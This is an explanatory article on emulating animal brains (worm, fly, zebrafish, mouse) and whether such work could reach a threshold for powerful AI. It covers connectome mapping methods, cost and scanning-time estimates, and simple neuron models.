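# Emulating animal brains, and whether it would be enough to build powerful AI

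## What it means to emulate an animal brain, and the threshold question

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would map the brain's cells and connections, work out how each kind behaves, and simulate them accurately enough that the software behaves as the brain does. Nobody has done this for any animal, although simplified models of worm and fruit-fly brains already run on ordinary computers.

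Most writing about brain emulation concerns human brains and the prospect of "uploading" a person, and treats animals as practice. But an emulated animal might matter for its own sake to anyone building artificial intelligence. A mouse finds its way about, learns what to fear and adapts when its surroundings change, all with less than half a cubic centimetre of brain. Engineers who could reproduce that in software might have all they need to build a powerful AI that is not a copy of any human, or they might have software that can only do what a mouse can do. The capability threshold is the point in emulation research at which the achievements so far are enough to build such an AI. It could lie at a finished animal emulation, some way beyond it, or well before it.

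### Neurons, synapses and brain regions

Neurons are the cells that do a brain's fast processing. A neuron collects electrical input through branching fibres and, when enough of it arrives, sends a pulse called a spike, lasting about a millisecond, down an output fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's output fibre meets another cell. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which most neuroscientists take to be the main physical basis of memory. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, spread more widely and change how whole populations of neurons respond. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

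All vertebrates, from fish to people, share a basic set of brain regions. The brainstem, at the bottom, is the oldest major part of the brain according to *How to evolve a brain* (2022). It keeps breathing and heartbeat going, controls sleep and waking, and contains many of the cells that release neuromodulators. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and so determines much of what an animal wants at a given moment. The thalamus relays sensory signals to the cortex and passes signals between cortical areas.

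The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, and perception, planning and (in people) language depend on it. Fish and birds lack the mammals' six-layered sheet but have related tissue called the pallium. Anatomists class the cortex as one form of pallium. The hippocampus, at the cortex's edge, forms memories of places and events. The basal ganglia help to select among competing actions and to learn which ones lead to reward, with dopamine as a teaching signal. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns from errors to correct the timing and accuracy of movement.

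These descriptions of what each region does are rough, since the regions work in loops and few abilities belong to one region alone. A region's neuron count is also not a good guide to its importance. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, with about 52 million in the cerebellum and only 8.6 million in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, according to figures collected from the literature in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

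### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincing new entries in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

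The distinction between simulating and emulating a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which also defines it mathematically. The brain has a state x(t). A rule f updates that state given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

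Taken strictly, this standard would rule out emulating brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated mouse would then only have to do something the original mouse might have done, rather than exactly what it would have done.

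How much must a model contain before it counts? Meeting a minimum does not make a model accurate, as Zanichelli and colleagues stress; it only makes the model a candidate. The summary on their project's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets out five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring;
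- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single electrical unit and ignore its branching shape;
- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

"Whole brain" has a numerical meaning too, which has changed from 90% of the neurons in the full report to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website. Ten per cent of a mouse's neurons is 7 million, so under the report's definition a modeller could leave out four-fifths of the neocortex and still claim a whole brain. The volume condition prevents this, because the cortex is large relative to the number of neurons it contains.

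The five requirements do not include learning. A model with permanently fixed connection strengths could meet all of them, and it would react as the animal does but never form a new memory. Other definitions would exclude such a frozen emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 project, sets a higher bar for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. He requires the model to include the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several electrical compartments each, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. In a separate essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he gives a shorter list that still includes changes in wiring due to activity, and says that no existing model has everything on it. So a headline announcing that somebody has emulated a fly could refer to a model that can learn or one that cannot.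 The difference is large for AI, since the ability to learn is most of what an engineer would want from an animal's brain.

Writers also disagree about what "simulation" and "emulation" mean. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* uses "simulation" for something very close to emulation, namely software that reacts to a poke or a light as the real worm would and keeps doing so without accumulating errors. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* defines a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation". Schons is inconsistent, calling language models brain simulations in the guide but denying in the essay that they are brain simulators. The least confusing option is to use "simulation" for any computer model of brain activity and "emulation" only for models that reproduce a particular brain's internal workings. A faithful copy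 of only some part or aspect of a brain, such as one region, cell type or learning rule, is then a partial emulation.

### Five brains

Nearly all the work aims at five species. The figures below are those of Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons (approx.) | Brain volume (mm³) | Vertebrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | No |
| Zebrafish, larva of 5–7 days | 100,000 | 0.08 | Yes |
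| Fruit fly (*Drosophila*), adult | 140,000 | 0.04 | No |
| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 420–460 | Yes |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | Yes |

The worm's neurons lie all along its body, with about half of them in the head, and only a few are thought to spike. The zebrafish count is for the larva; an adult has around 10 million neurons.

From fly to mouse to human, brain volume grows faster than the number of neurons. A cubic millimetre of fly brain holds about 3.5 million neurons, compared with about 160,000 in a mouse and fewer than 100,000 in a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also notes that a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but 10,000 times the brain volume. Mapping a whole brain requires imaging its entire volume.

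This is one reason researchers expect to begin with brains of under a million neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* gives another: only in such small brains can anyone hope to record nearly every neuron at work and compare the recordings with the wiring. The at-a-glance summary suggests that emulations at this scale could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars per project. That forecast comes from people who want such projects funded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

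The small brains of the fly and the larval zebrafish each have a drawback for the threshold question. A fly walks, flies, courts, fights and remembers, but its brain lacks the vertebrate layout, so an emulated fly would reveal little about how a cortex or a hippocampus works. The larval zebrafish has a small version of the vertebrate layout. It hunts and can learn to associate a place with an electric shock, but its memory and range of behaviour are limited at the age when researchers usually record from it. The first vertebrate emulation, if it comes, will probably be of an animal less than two weeks old.

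### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, brought together specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology for two days to discuss what whole-brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a roadmap the following year. They left out ethics and personal identity and called it a first draft. The roadmap has supplied much of the field's vocabulary, including terms used in the 2025 definitions.

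*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* centrally claims that one can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. Doing so requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and connections, and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If the parts and their interactions are right, the behaviour follows, whether or not anybody can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that researchers could gain full knowledge of the components without learning how they give rise to intelligence. They still think some understanding is necessary, because modellers have to know which data matter and need some grasp of what the whole brain does in order to test the copy.

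An essay on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells*, makes the same point by contrasting two routes to human-level AI. Ordinary AI research has to find substitutes for nearly everything useful that a brain does, while emulation needs them only for what a brain cell does, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out.

The claim rests on an assumption the roadmap calls scale separation, which is that brains have some level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Digital computers have such a level, since one can copy their logic operations and ignore the details of the electric currents. If brains have no such level, or if it lies very far down, emulation becomes severely limited or impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels, from whole functional modules to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most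 workshop participants placed the necessary level between the fourth, networks of spiking neurons, and the sixth, which adds electrical currents within cells and the concentrations of chemicals. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. Nobody has settled the matter since, and the choice of level largely determines how much computing power an emulation needs.

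The roadmap also gives a ladder of success criteria:

1. a parts list, meaning an inventory of every kind of object at some scale with its properties and interactions, together with a complete high-resolution scan;
2. a brain database, which combines the two;
3. a functional emulation, which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep or wakefulness;
4. a species-generic emulation, with the full range of the species' behaviour and its full capacity to learn;
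5. an individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills;
6. emulations that fill a person's social role, have conscious experience, or count as the same person.

Someone who knew the original animal should be able to recognise it in a level-five emulation. A person hoping to survive as software would need at least that level. An engineer who wants a non-human AI has no need for it to resemble a particular mouse, so the important level for that purpose is level four, the first that includes the capacity to learn. The frozen emulations that the 2025 minimum allows would stop at level three.

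The roadmap treats animals as milestones: first a simple organism such as the worm, then an invertebrate that can learn, a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. It barely discusses what somebody might build after reaching one of the earlier stages, but it does mention that success in parts of the work could help AI, for instance if engineers could run "cortical microcircuitry and learning rules" efficiently as a general learning system.

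### Three versions of the threshold claim

That remark can lead to several different claims that are easy to confuse, and all of them depend on what "powerful" means. Language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks, as Schons points out, so doing something clever is not enough to qualify. A reasonable definition is a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do, including kinds of work that are new to it.

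The strong version of the claim is that a finished animal emulation would be powerful AI without any changes to the emulation itself. Engineers could buy more computers, run it faster or make copies of it. The difficulty is that a faithful emulation of a mouse behaves like a mouse, so any further power would have to come from speed, the number of copies, or abilities that a mouse has but never needs.

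The middle version lets engineers modify the emulation. They might enlarge the cortex, replace hunger and fear with other drives, or train the emulation for the equivalent of decades on material no mouse has ever encountered. What they could achieve depends heavily on how the emulation was made. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a hypothetical perfect human upload in the form of an uninterpretable "binary blob", which runs well but mostly breaks when anyone alters it, and contrasts it with an upload whose makers understand how it works and can modify it to be more capable. Similarly, if the makers of a mouse emulation understood only the parts, as the roadmap permits, they could run it but would have little idea how to improve it. They could still retrain it, because the brain's own learning rules would make the necessary changes, but a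 frozen emulation has no such rules and so couldn't be retrained.

On the weak version, no one has to finish an emulation. The knowledge and tools that researchers gain along the way are enough, perhaps because a learning rule or circuit design from the cortex works well in an otherwise conventional AI system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* relies on a similar claim, that work toward emulation will produce partial understandings of the brain and that any powerful ones will probably find their way into mainstream AI research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning, which reads out the state of a particular brain much as one might read out the weights of an artificial neural network, from "functionalization", the largely independent problem of how the scanned parts work. The weak version needs some functionalization but may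 not need a complete scan of any brain.

The weak version can hold even if the strong and middle versions fail, and it would put the threshold earliest, possibly years before an emulated animal does anything recognisable. It is also in tension with the roadmap's central claim that researchers can copy a brain while understanding only its parts. If that claim is right, they may finish the emulation having learned very little that an AI company could use. If copying a brain instead requires understanding how circuits learn and compute, they will gain the useful knowledge before they finish the copy.

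## Mapping the wiring of a brain

Researchers can collect a connectome from a dead brain, unlike most of the data an emulation needs. To record living neurons, they must contend with scattered light, heat and an animal that moves. Preserved tissue keeps for years, and a laboratory can divide it among as many microscopes as it can afford. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore judge that mapping a whole mammalian brain is technically hard but not fundamentally limited, whereas they expect recording every neuron in one to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. The strong and middle versions of the threshold claim depend on a map of a whole animal. The weak version might need only one well-mapped region, and the largest mouse projects are now mapping single regions.

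### From tissue to wiring diagram

The thinnest axons (the output fibres of neurons) are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Microscopists need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side to follow the fibres and find the synapses. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains a million billion voxels.

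The standard method uses electron microscopes. Technicians pump preservative chemicals through the brain as they kill the animal, then take the brain out and soak it in a heavy metal, usually osmium. The metal sticks to cell membranes and dense clusters of protein, so the outline of every cell shows up under the electron beam.

The next step is to slice the tissue. In one approach, a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, which operators collect on grids, tape or silicon wafers and image one at a time. In another, the block goes into the microscope uncut, and the microscope images the exposed face before a knife or an ion beam removes the next layer. Ion beams can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which gives the best resolution in depth, but knives are faster over large areas. Technicians first have to cut a large brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, and clean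 cuts are harder to make in bigger brains.

The fastest scanning electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They collect up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Including downtime and sample changes, they average 100 to 200 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume. If two sections are misaligned, a fibre appears to jump sideways between them and is easy to lose in later tracing. Neural networks segment the volume, deciding which voxels belong to which cell. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different neurons. Both are hard to avoid over long distances. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so a program that averaged one error per 50,000 images would trace only 37% of such axons correctly.

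Human proofreaders therefore check the traced neurons on screen, reattaching lost branches and cutting false joins. Other software finds the synapses. FlyWire, a project to map the brain of a female fruit fly, used programs that tagged the sending and receiving sides of each likely synapse and, for most neurons, identified the main neurotransmitter (the chemical released at synapses). The result is a very large table, whose entry W(i, j) is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, and a record of every cell's shape and position.

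### Electron beams or swollen tissue

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, much too coarse to trace axons. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed a slice of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the tissue's proteins apart. After a 20-fold expansion, 250 nanometres under the microscope corresponds to about 12 nanometres of the original brain.

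The best demonstration for wiring maps so far is LICONN, a method published in 2025. Researchers expanded small samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, imaged them on a standard light microscope and traced the neurons about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects do. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
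| Resolution | 10 nm or better across the image; 5–100 nm in depth, depending on the cutting method | about 20 nm across the image, 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
| Sustained speed of one microscope | 100–200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second (LICONN) |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per advanced microscope | a standard confocal light microscope |
| Molecules identified | very few | about 20 proteins, after repeated staining |

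Because LICONN's voxels are larger, the difference in speed is smaller when measured by volume of tissue. One light microscope images about a fifth as much tissue per hour as a top electron microscope, and the light microscope costs far less. Faster optics could close the gap without any change to the chemistry.

The difference in molecular detail is likely to last longer. A grey electron micrograph shows that a synapse exists and how big it is, but seldom which proteins it contains. Expanded tissue takes up fluorescent antibodies, each of which binds to one protein. The LICONN team stained for proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also stained astrocytes, a kind of non-neuronal cell, for a protein of gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Gap junctions are about 2 nanometres wide and are hard to find at scale with electron microscopy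 alone. The team also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed in larger samples.

X-ray microscopes are a possible third route. They can image through several cubic millimetres of tissue at a resolution approaching 30 nanometres, so the brain needs much less slicing. But they generally depend on beamlines at synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators with long queues of users. The method is also years behind the other two.

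### What has been mapped so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986. They traced the roundworm's 300 neurons by hand, combining images from several animals. Schons puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million in all. There are now ten complete worm connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development.

The map of a whole adult fly brain came nearly 40 years after the worm's. FlyWire began proofreading in 2019 and published its map in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Schons estimates that one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. At that rate, the whole brain would take one person 23 to 35 years of full-time work. The figure usually quoted for FlyWire, 33 person-years, falls within that range.

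In September 2026 an international team announced a map of a second adult fly, this time a male. It has 166,700 neurons, according to a press release on WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a fully proofread map of the central brain, the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. FlyWire's 2024 map covers only the brain. Since commands to the legs and wings pass through the nerve cord, the male map is a better starting point for a model fly that has to move a body. It also allows the first synapse-level comparison of male and female fly brains, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). With only one fly of each sex, though, it is hard to tell sex differences from individual variation.

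The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete wiring map of its brain. Several laboratories have imaged whole larval brains. In the most ambitious project, researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this work had cost more than $10 million since 2019, that proofreading was the most laborious part, and that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

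No mammal's brain is close to being fully mapped. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project. Researchers recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched video clips. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 slices, and a Princeton group traced the cells with AI (Princeton University, 2025). The cube contains more than 200,000 cells, four kilometres of axons and 523 million synapses (Neuroscience News, *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*). About 120,000 of the cells are neurons, and proofreaders had completed roughly 1,700 of them, under 2%, as of Zanichelli et al. (2025). In the corresponding cubic millimetre of human cortex, 104 of about 16,000 neurons were finished.

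The newest mouse work is part of BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to map the entire mouse brain at the level of synapses and the human brain more coarsely. A centre at Harvard plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation. This should produce tens of petabytes of data, and the whole mouse brain is 50 times larger, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024). The Allen Institute has another centre and also plans projects on the mouse's basal ganglia and on motor circuits in mice and monkeys. According to Schons, the programme should have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and built the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The hippocampus and basal ganglia are both central to learning, so these partial maps may matter to the weak version of the threshold claim well before anyone maps a whole mouse brain.

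### The price of a mouse

Most discussion of cost starts from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical research charity. According to Schons, the report estimates that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) cites the same report for the cost of the steps in between, alignment and segmentation, which would be $400 million a year for two years. On these numbers, proofreading would be 86% to 95% of the total cost.

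Proofreading dominates because mouse neurons are much bigger and more branched than a fly's. Proofreading just the local part of the axon of one pyramidal cell, the large neuron typical of the cortex, takes about 40 hours, compared with under half an hour for a whole fly neuron. Wellcome estimates that a mouse brain would need around 100,000 person-years, or less than three hours for each of its 70 million neurons. The average should be well below 40 hours, since more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are very small. But at 40 hours each, the 8.6 million neurons of the neocortex alone would take 172,000 person-years, so Wellcome's estimate for the whole brain is not inflated.

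The cost of the labour depends heavily on who does it. A hundred thousand person-years is about 200 million hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the work would cost $2 billion, though they say only that proofreading a mouse brain could reach "upwards of $1 billion". A bill of $7–21 billion would mean paying $35 to $105 an hour.

The imaging estimate is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the running cost of an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, running 20 machines for five years would cost at least $900 million. Wellcome's lower figure makes sense only for a dedicated facility that runs its machines around the clock.

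Two developments since 2023 have changed the outlook for proofreading. One is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in May 2025. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then uses a larger region to score how much each candidate resembles a real cell. On high-quality electron-microscope images, this made proofreading 84 times as productive. Dividing Wellcome's range by 84 gives $83–250 million, which is about what the imaging would cost.

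Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work, a 500-cubic-millimetre brain would need 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, which is 1/27 of Wellcome's estimate. This reduction is smaller than the headline figure, but it would still bring the cost down to hundreds of millions of dollars. Both calculations depend on the software working as well across a whole brain, with its damaged and missing sections, as it did on good images.

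The other development comes from E11 Bio, the non-profit organisation where Payne works. Its method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers genetically engineer neurons so that each produces a random combination of protein tags. They expand the tissue, stain it for one group of tags after another and read each cell's combination as a barcode. If a section is damaged, software can match the fragments on either side by their barcodes, without a continuous trace. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. Even if every combination were equally common, about 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each one, so the software would also have to use position and shape.

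Getting the tags into the cells may be harder than reading them. Viruses carry the genes, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses reaches 5% to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into the bloodstream. The proteins also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the barcode at the far end of an axon may look slightly different from the one in its cell body.

Payne predicted in December 2024 that barcoding, cheaper microscopes and more efficient software would cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold, and that a complete one was possible within five years. Mapping each later mouse might then cost $10 million to a few tens of millions. This is a developer's forecast for its own technology, and it assumes that barcode diversity and image volume will both grow roughly tenfold every year. Schons is nearly as hopeful, though he gives $100 million for a mouse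 in one part of his essay and the low hundreds of millions for the first one in another. A cost of hundreds of millions of dollars now looks more realistic than tens of billions, but the evidence comes from small samples, and proofreaders have yet to finish a single cubic millimetre of any mammal's brain.

### Cost per neuron

Dividing a budget by the number of neurons gives a target to compare with past projects. For a $1 billion mouse map, the whole process from tissue to finished wiring can cost at most about $14 per neuron, which Schons rounds down to $10. A human map would have to cost about $1.16 per neuron on a $100 billion budget, or about a cent on a $1 billion budget. Recent fly and zebrafish projects have cost around $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone has cost up to $1,000 per neuron.

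In their at-a-glance summary, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. The projection is based on one worm, a few fly and fish projects, and experts' estimates of current prices. None of the completed projects involved a mammal.

Cost per neuron also understates the difficulty of mapping larger brains, because they have more tissue per neuron and imaging costs depend on the amount of tissue. At $100 per neuron, mapping a fly brain costs about $350 million per cubic millimetre. Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would allow only $2 million per cubic millimetre, and mapping a human brain for $100 billion would allow about $83,000. From fly to mouse, the cost per neuron has to fall sevenfold, while the cost per cubic millimetre has to fall about 175-fold. From mouse to human, they have to fall 12-fold and 24-fold.

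### Scanning time, from mouse to human

Of all the steps, AI can speed up imaging the least, because somebody has to prepare every piece of tissue and put it under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the 91-beam electron microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, would take about four years to scan 500 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain, at 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times that volume. The same scaling works for expansion microscopy, starting from LICONN's measured speed of 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours.

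| Microscope | Mouse (machine-years) | Human (machine-years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | Projection from the present sustained speed |
| Expansion, standard light microscope | 370 | 890,000 | Projection from the speed measured on a tiny sample |
| Expansion, fast light-sheet microscope | 7 | 16,000 | Projection for a combination nobody has yet built |

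The last row assumes a light-sheet microscope that collects voxels 56 times as fast as LICONN's microscope did. Light-sheet microscopes illuminate one thin plane of tissue at a time. Existing ones reach that speed only at a resolution too coarse to trace every neuron.

Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 electron microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost between about $10 billion and $190 billion, and only a handful of facilities in the world currently have more than one or two machines of this class. The hypothetical light-sheet system would need 1,600 microscopes. If expansion microscopy delivers that speed at full resolution, scanning a human brain becomes a large industrial project. Otherwise, the cost of microscopes alone may rule out a human map, though a mouse map would remain affordable with either technology.

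Storing the images is a smaller obstacle. Imaging a mouse brain at 10 nanometres produces about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data, and Payne estimates that keeping the raw data for one mouse in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage estimated to exist worldwide in 2025. But compression software can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the data for a human brain to around 20 exabytes. A laboratory could also process images as they arrive and keep only the results, though it might discard something that later turns out to matter.

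### What a connectome leaves out

Even a perfect wiring map of a mouse's brain would leave out much of what determines how the brain behaves. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, praise FlyWire's anatomy but point out that it omits key factors that determine when neurons fire, how they combine their inputs and how their behaviour changes with the brain's state.

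Synaptic strength is one of the gaps. Modellers can estimate it roughly from the number and size of the synapses between two cells, and for some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in the receiving cell's response. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and an electron micrograph may not even show whether a synapse is silent, meaning present but without effect.

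Part of the reason is that a synapse's strength depends on receptors, the proteins on the receiving cell that detect the neurotransmitter. Different receptors for the same neurotransmitter respond at different speeds and with different effects, and their exact arrangement within the synapse also matters. Electron microscopy cannot distinguish receptor types by shape. Software can often infer which neurotransmitter a fly neuron releases, as FlyWire's did, but predicting the effect also requires knowing the receptors.

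A neuron's electrical properties are missing too. How readily a neuron fires, and whether it fires steadily or in bursts, depends on its ion channels, proteins in its membrane that let charged atoms in and out. Two neurons with the same shape and connections can respond differently to the same input if they have different channels.

Neuromodulators and small proteins called neuropeptides bypass synapses and act on any cell with the right receptor, so there is no wire to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues count hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. A map of dead tissue cannot show how much of each was present at a given moment while the animal was alive, although receptor locations would show which cells could respond.

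Expansion microscopy could fill some of these gaps by staining for receptors and channels, but a stained image would still not show a synapse's strength directly. To infer it, researchers would first have to learn how protein content relates to electrical behaviour, by measuring living cells and then imaging the same cells with molecular labels. Kording and colleagues say that no standardised collection of such paired measurements exists, and they see this as the main obstacle to turning images into working models.

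Nobody knows how many kinds of molecule a map would need to include. Current methods can map about 20 proteins in small samples, and Schons says an accurate model of a neuron's activity might require hundreds. An electron-microscope map of a mouse brain made in the next few years would show the wiring and the shapes of the cells, but modellers would have to estimate most of the rest from measurements on other animals.

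## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model

To run a connectome as software, modellers need an equation for each neuron and a number for each connection. The equation describes the neuron's fast dynamics, or how it responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds while connection strengths stay fixed. A wiring map lacks most of the measurements needed to determine these equations and numbers, so modellers have to assume the missing values, fit them to other data, or find a method that doesn't need them.

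### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most whole-brain models start from the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats a cell as a leaky store of electric charge. Inputs push the cell's voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back to a resting value when they stop. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. The version that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used for the fly has two equations:

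dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

v is the neuron's voltage and g is the combined drive from its synapses, both in millivolts. V_rest, the resting voltage, is −52 mV. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast the effect of an incoming spike fades. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches the threshold of −45 mV. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike changes g in the neuron's target cells 1.8 milliseconds later. The change in each target cell is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two cells, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition.

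Suppose an upstream cell makes 100 excitatory synapses onto a resting neuron and sends it two spikes that arrive 5 milliseconds apart. Each spike adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to g. If the computer updates the equations every millisecond, g loses a fifth of its value at each step, and the voltage changes by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's current height above rest. The voltage starts at rest, so it rises by 27.5/20 ≈ 1.4 mV in the first step.

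| Time (ms) | Drive g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 9.0 + 27.5 = 36.5 | −47.9 | Second spike arrives |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | reset to 0 | −44.3, reset to −52.0 | Neuron fires |

The first spike alone would have raised the voltage by less than 5 mV, too little to make the neuron fire. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses or more, so neurons mostly fire when several inputs are active together. If the 100 synapses were inhibitory, the voltage would dip below −52 mV and recover. This would not affect the rest of the brain, because the neuron was not firing before the dip.

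### Neurons with channels and branches

Real neurons have no fixed threshold. Their spikes come from ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes, a process that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described in 1952 using the giant axon of the squid:

C dv/dt = I − G_Na m³h (v − E_Na) − G_K n⁴ (v − E_K) − G_L (v − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each G is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on the voltage. The equations produce spikes without the modeller adding them. A rising voltage opens sodium channels, which raise it further, until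 the sodium gates shut and the potassium channels bring it down again.

A multi-compartment model also includes the neuron's shape. It divides the cell into short segments, gives each segment its own equation, and lets current flow between neighbouring segments in proportion to their voltage difference. An input at the tip of a long branch then reaches the cell body weaker and later than one nearer the body, as it does in a real neuron.

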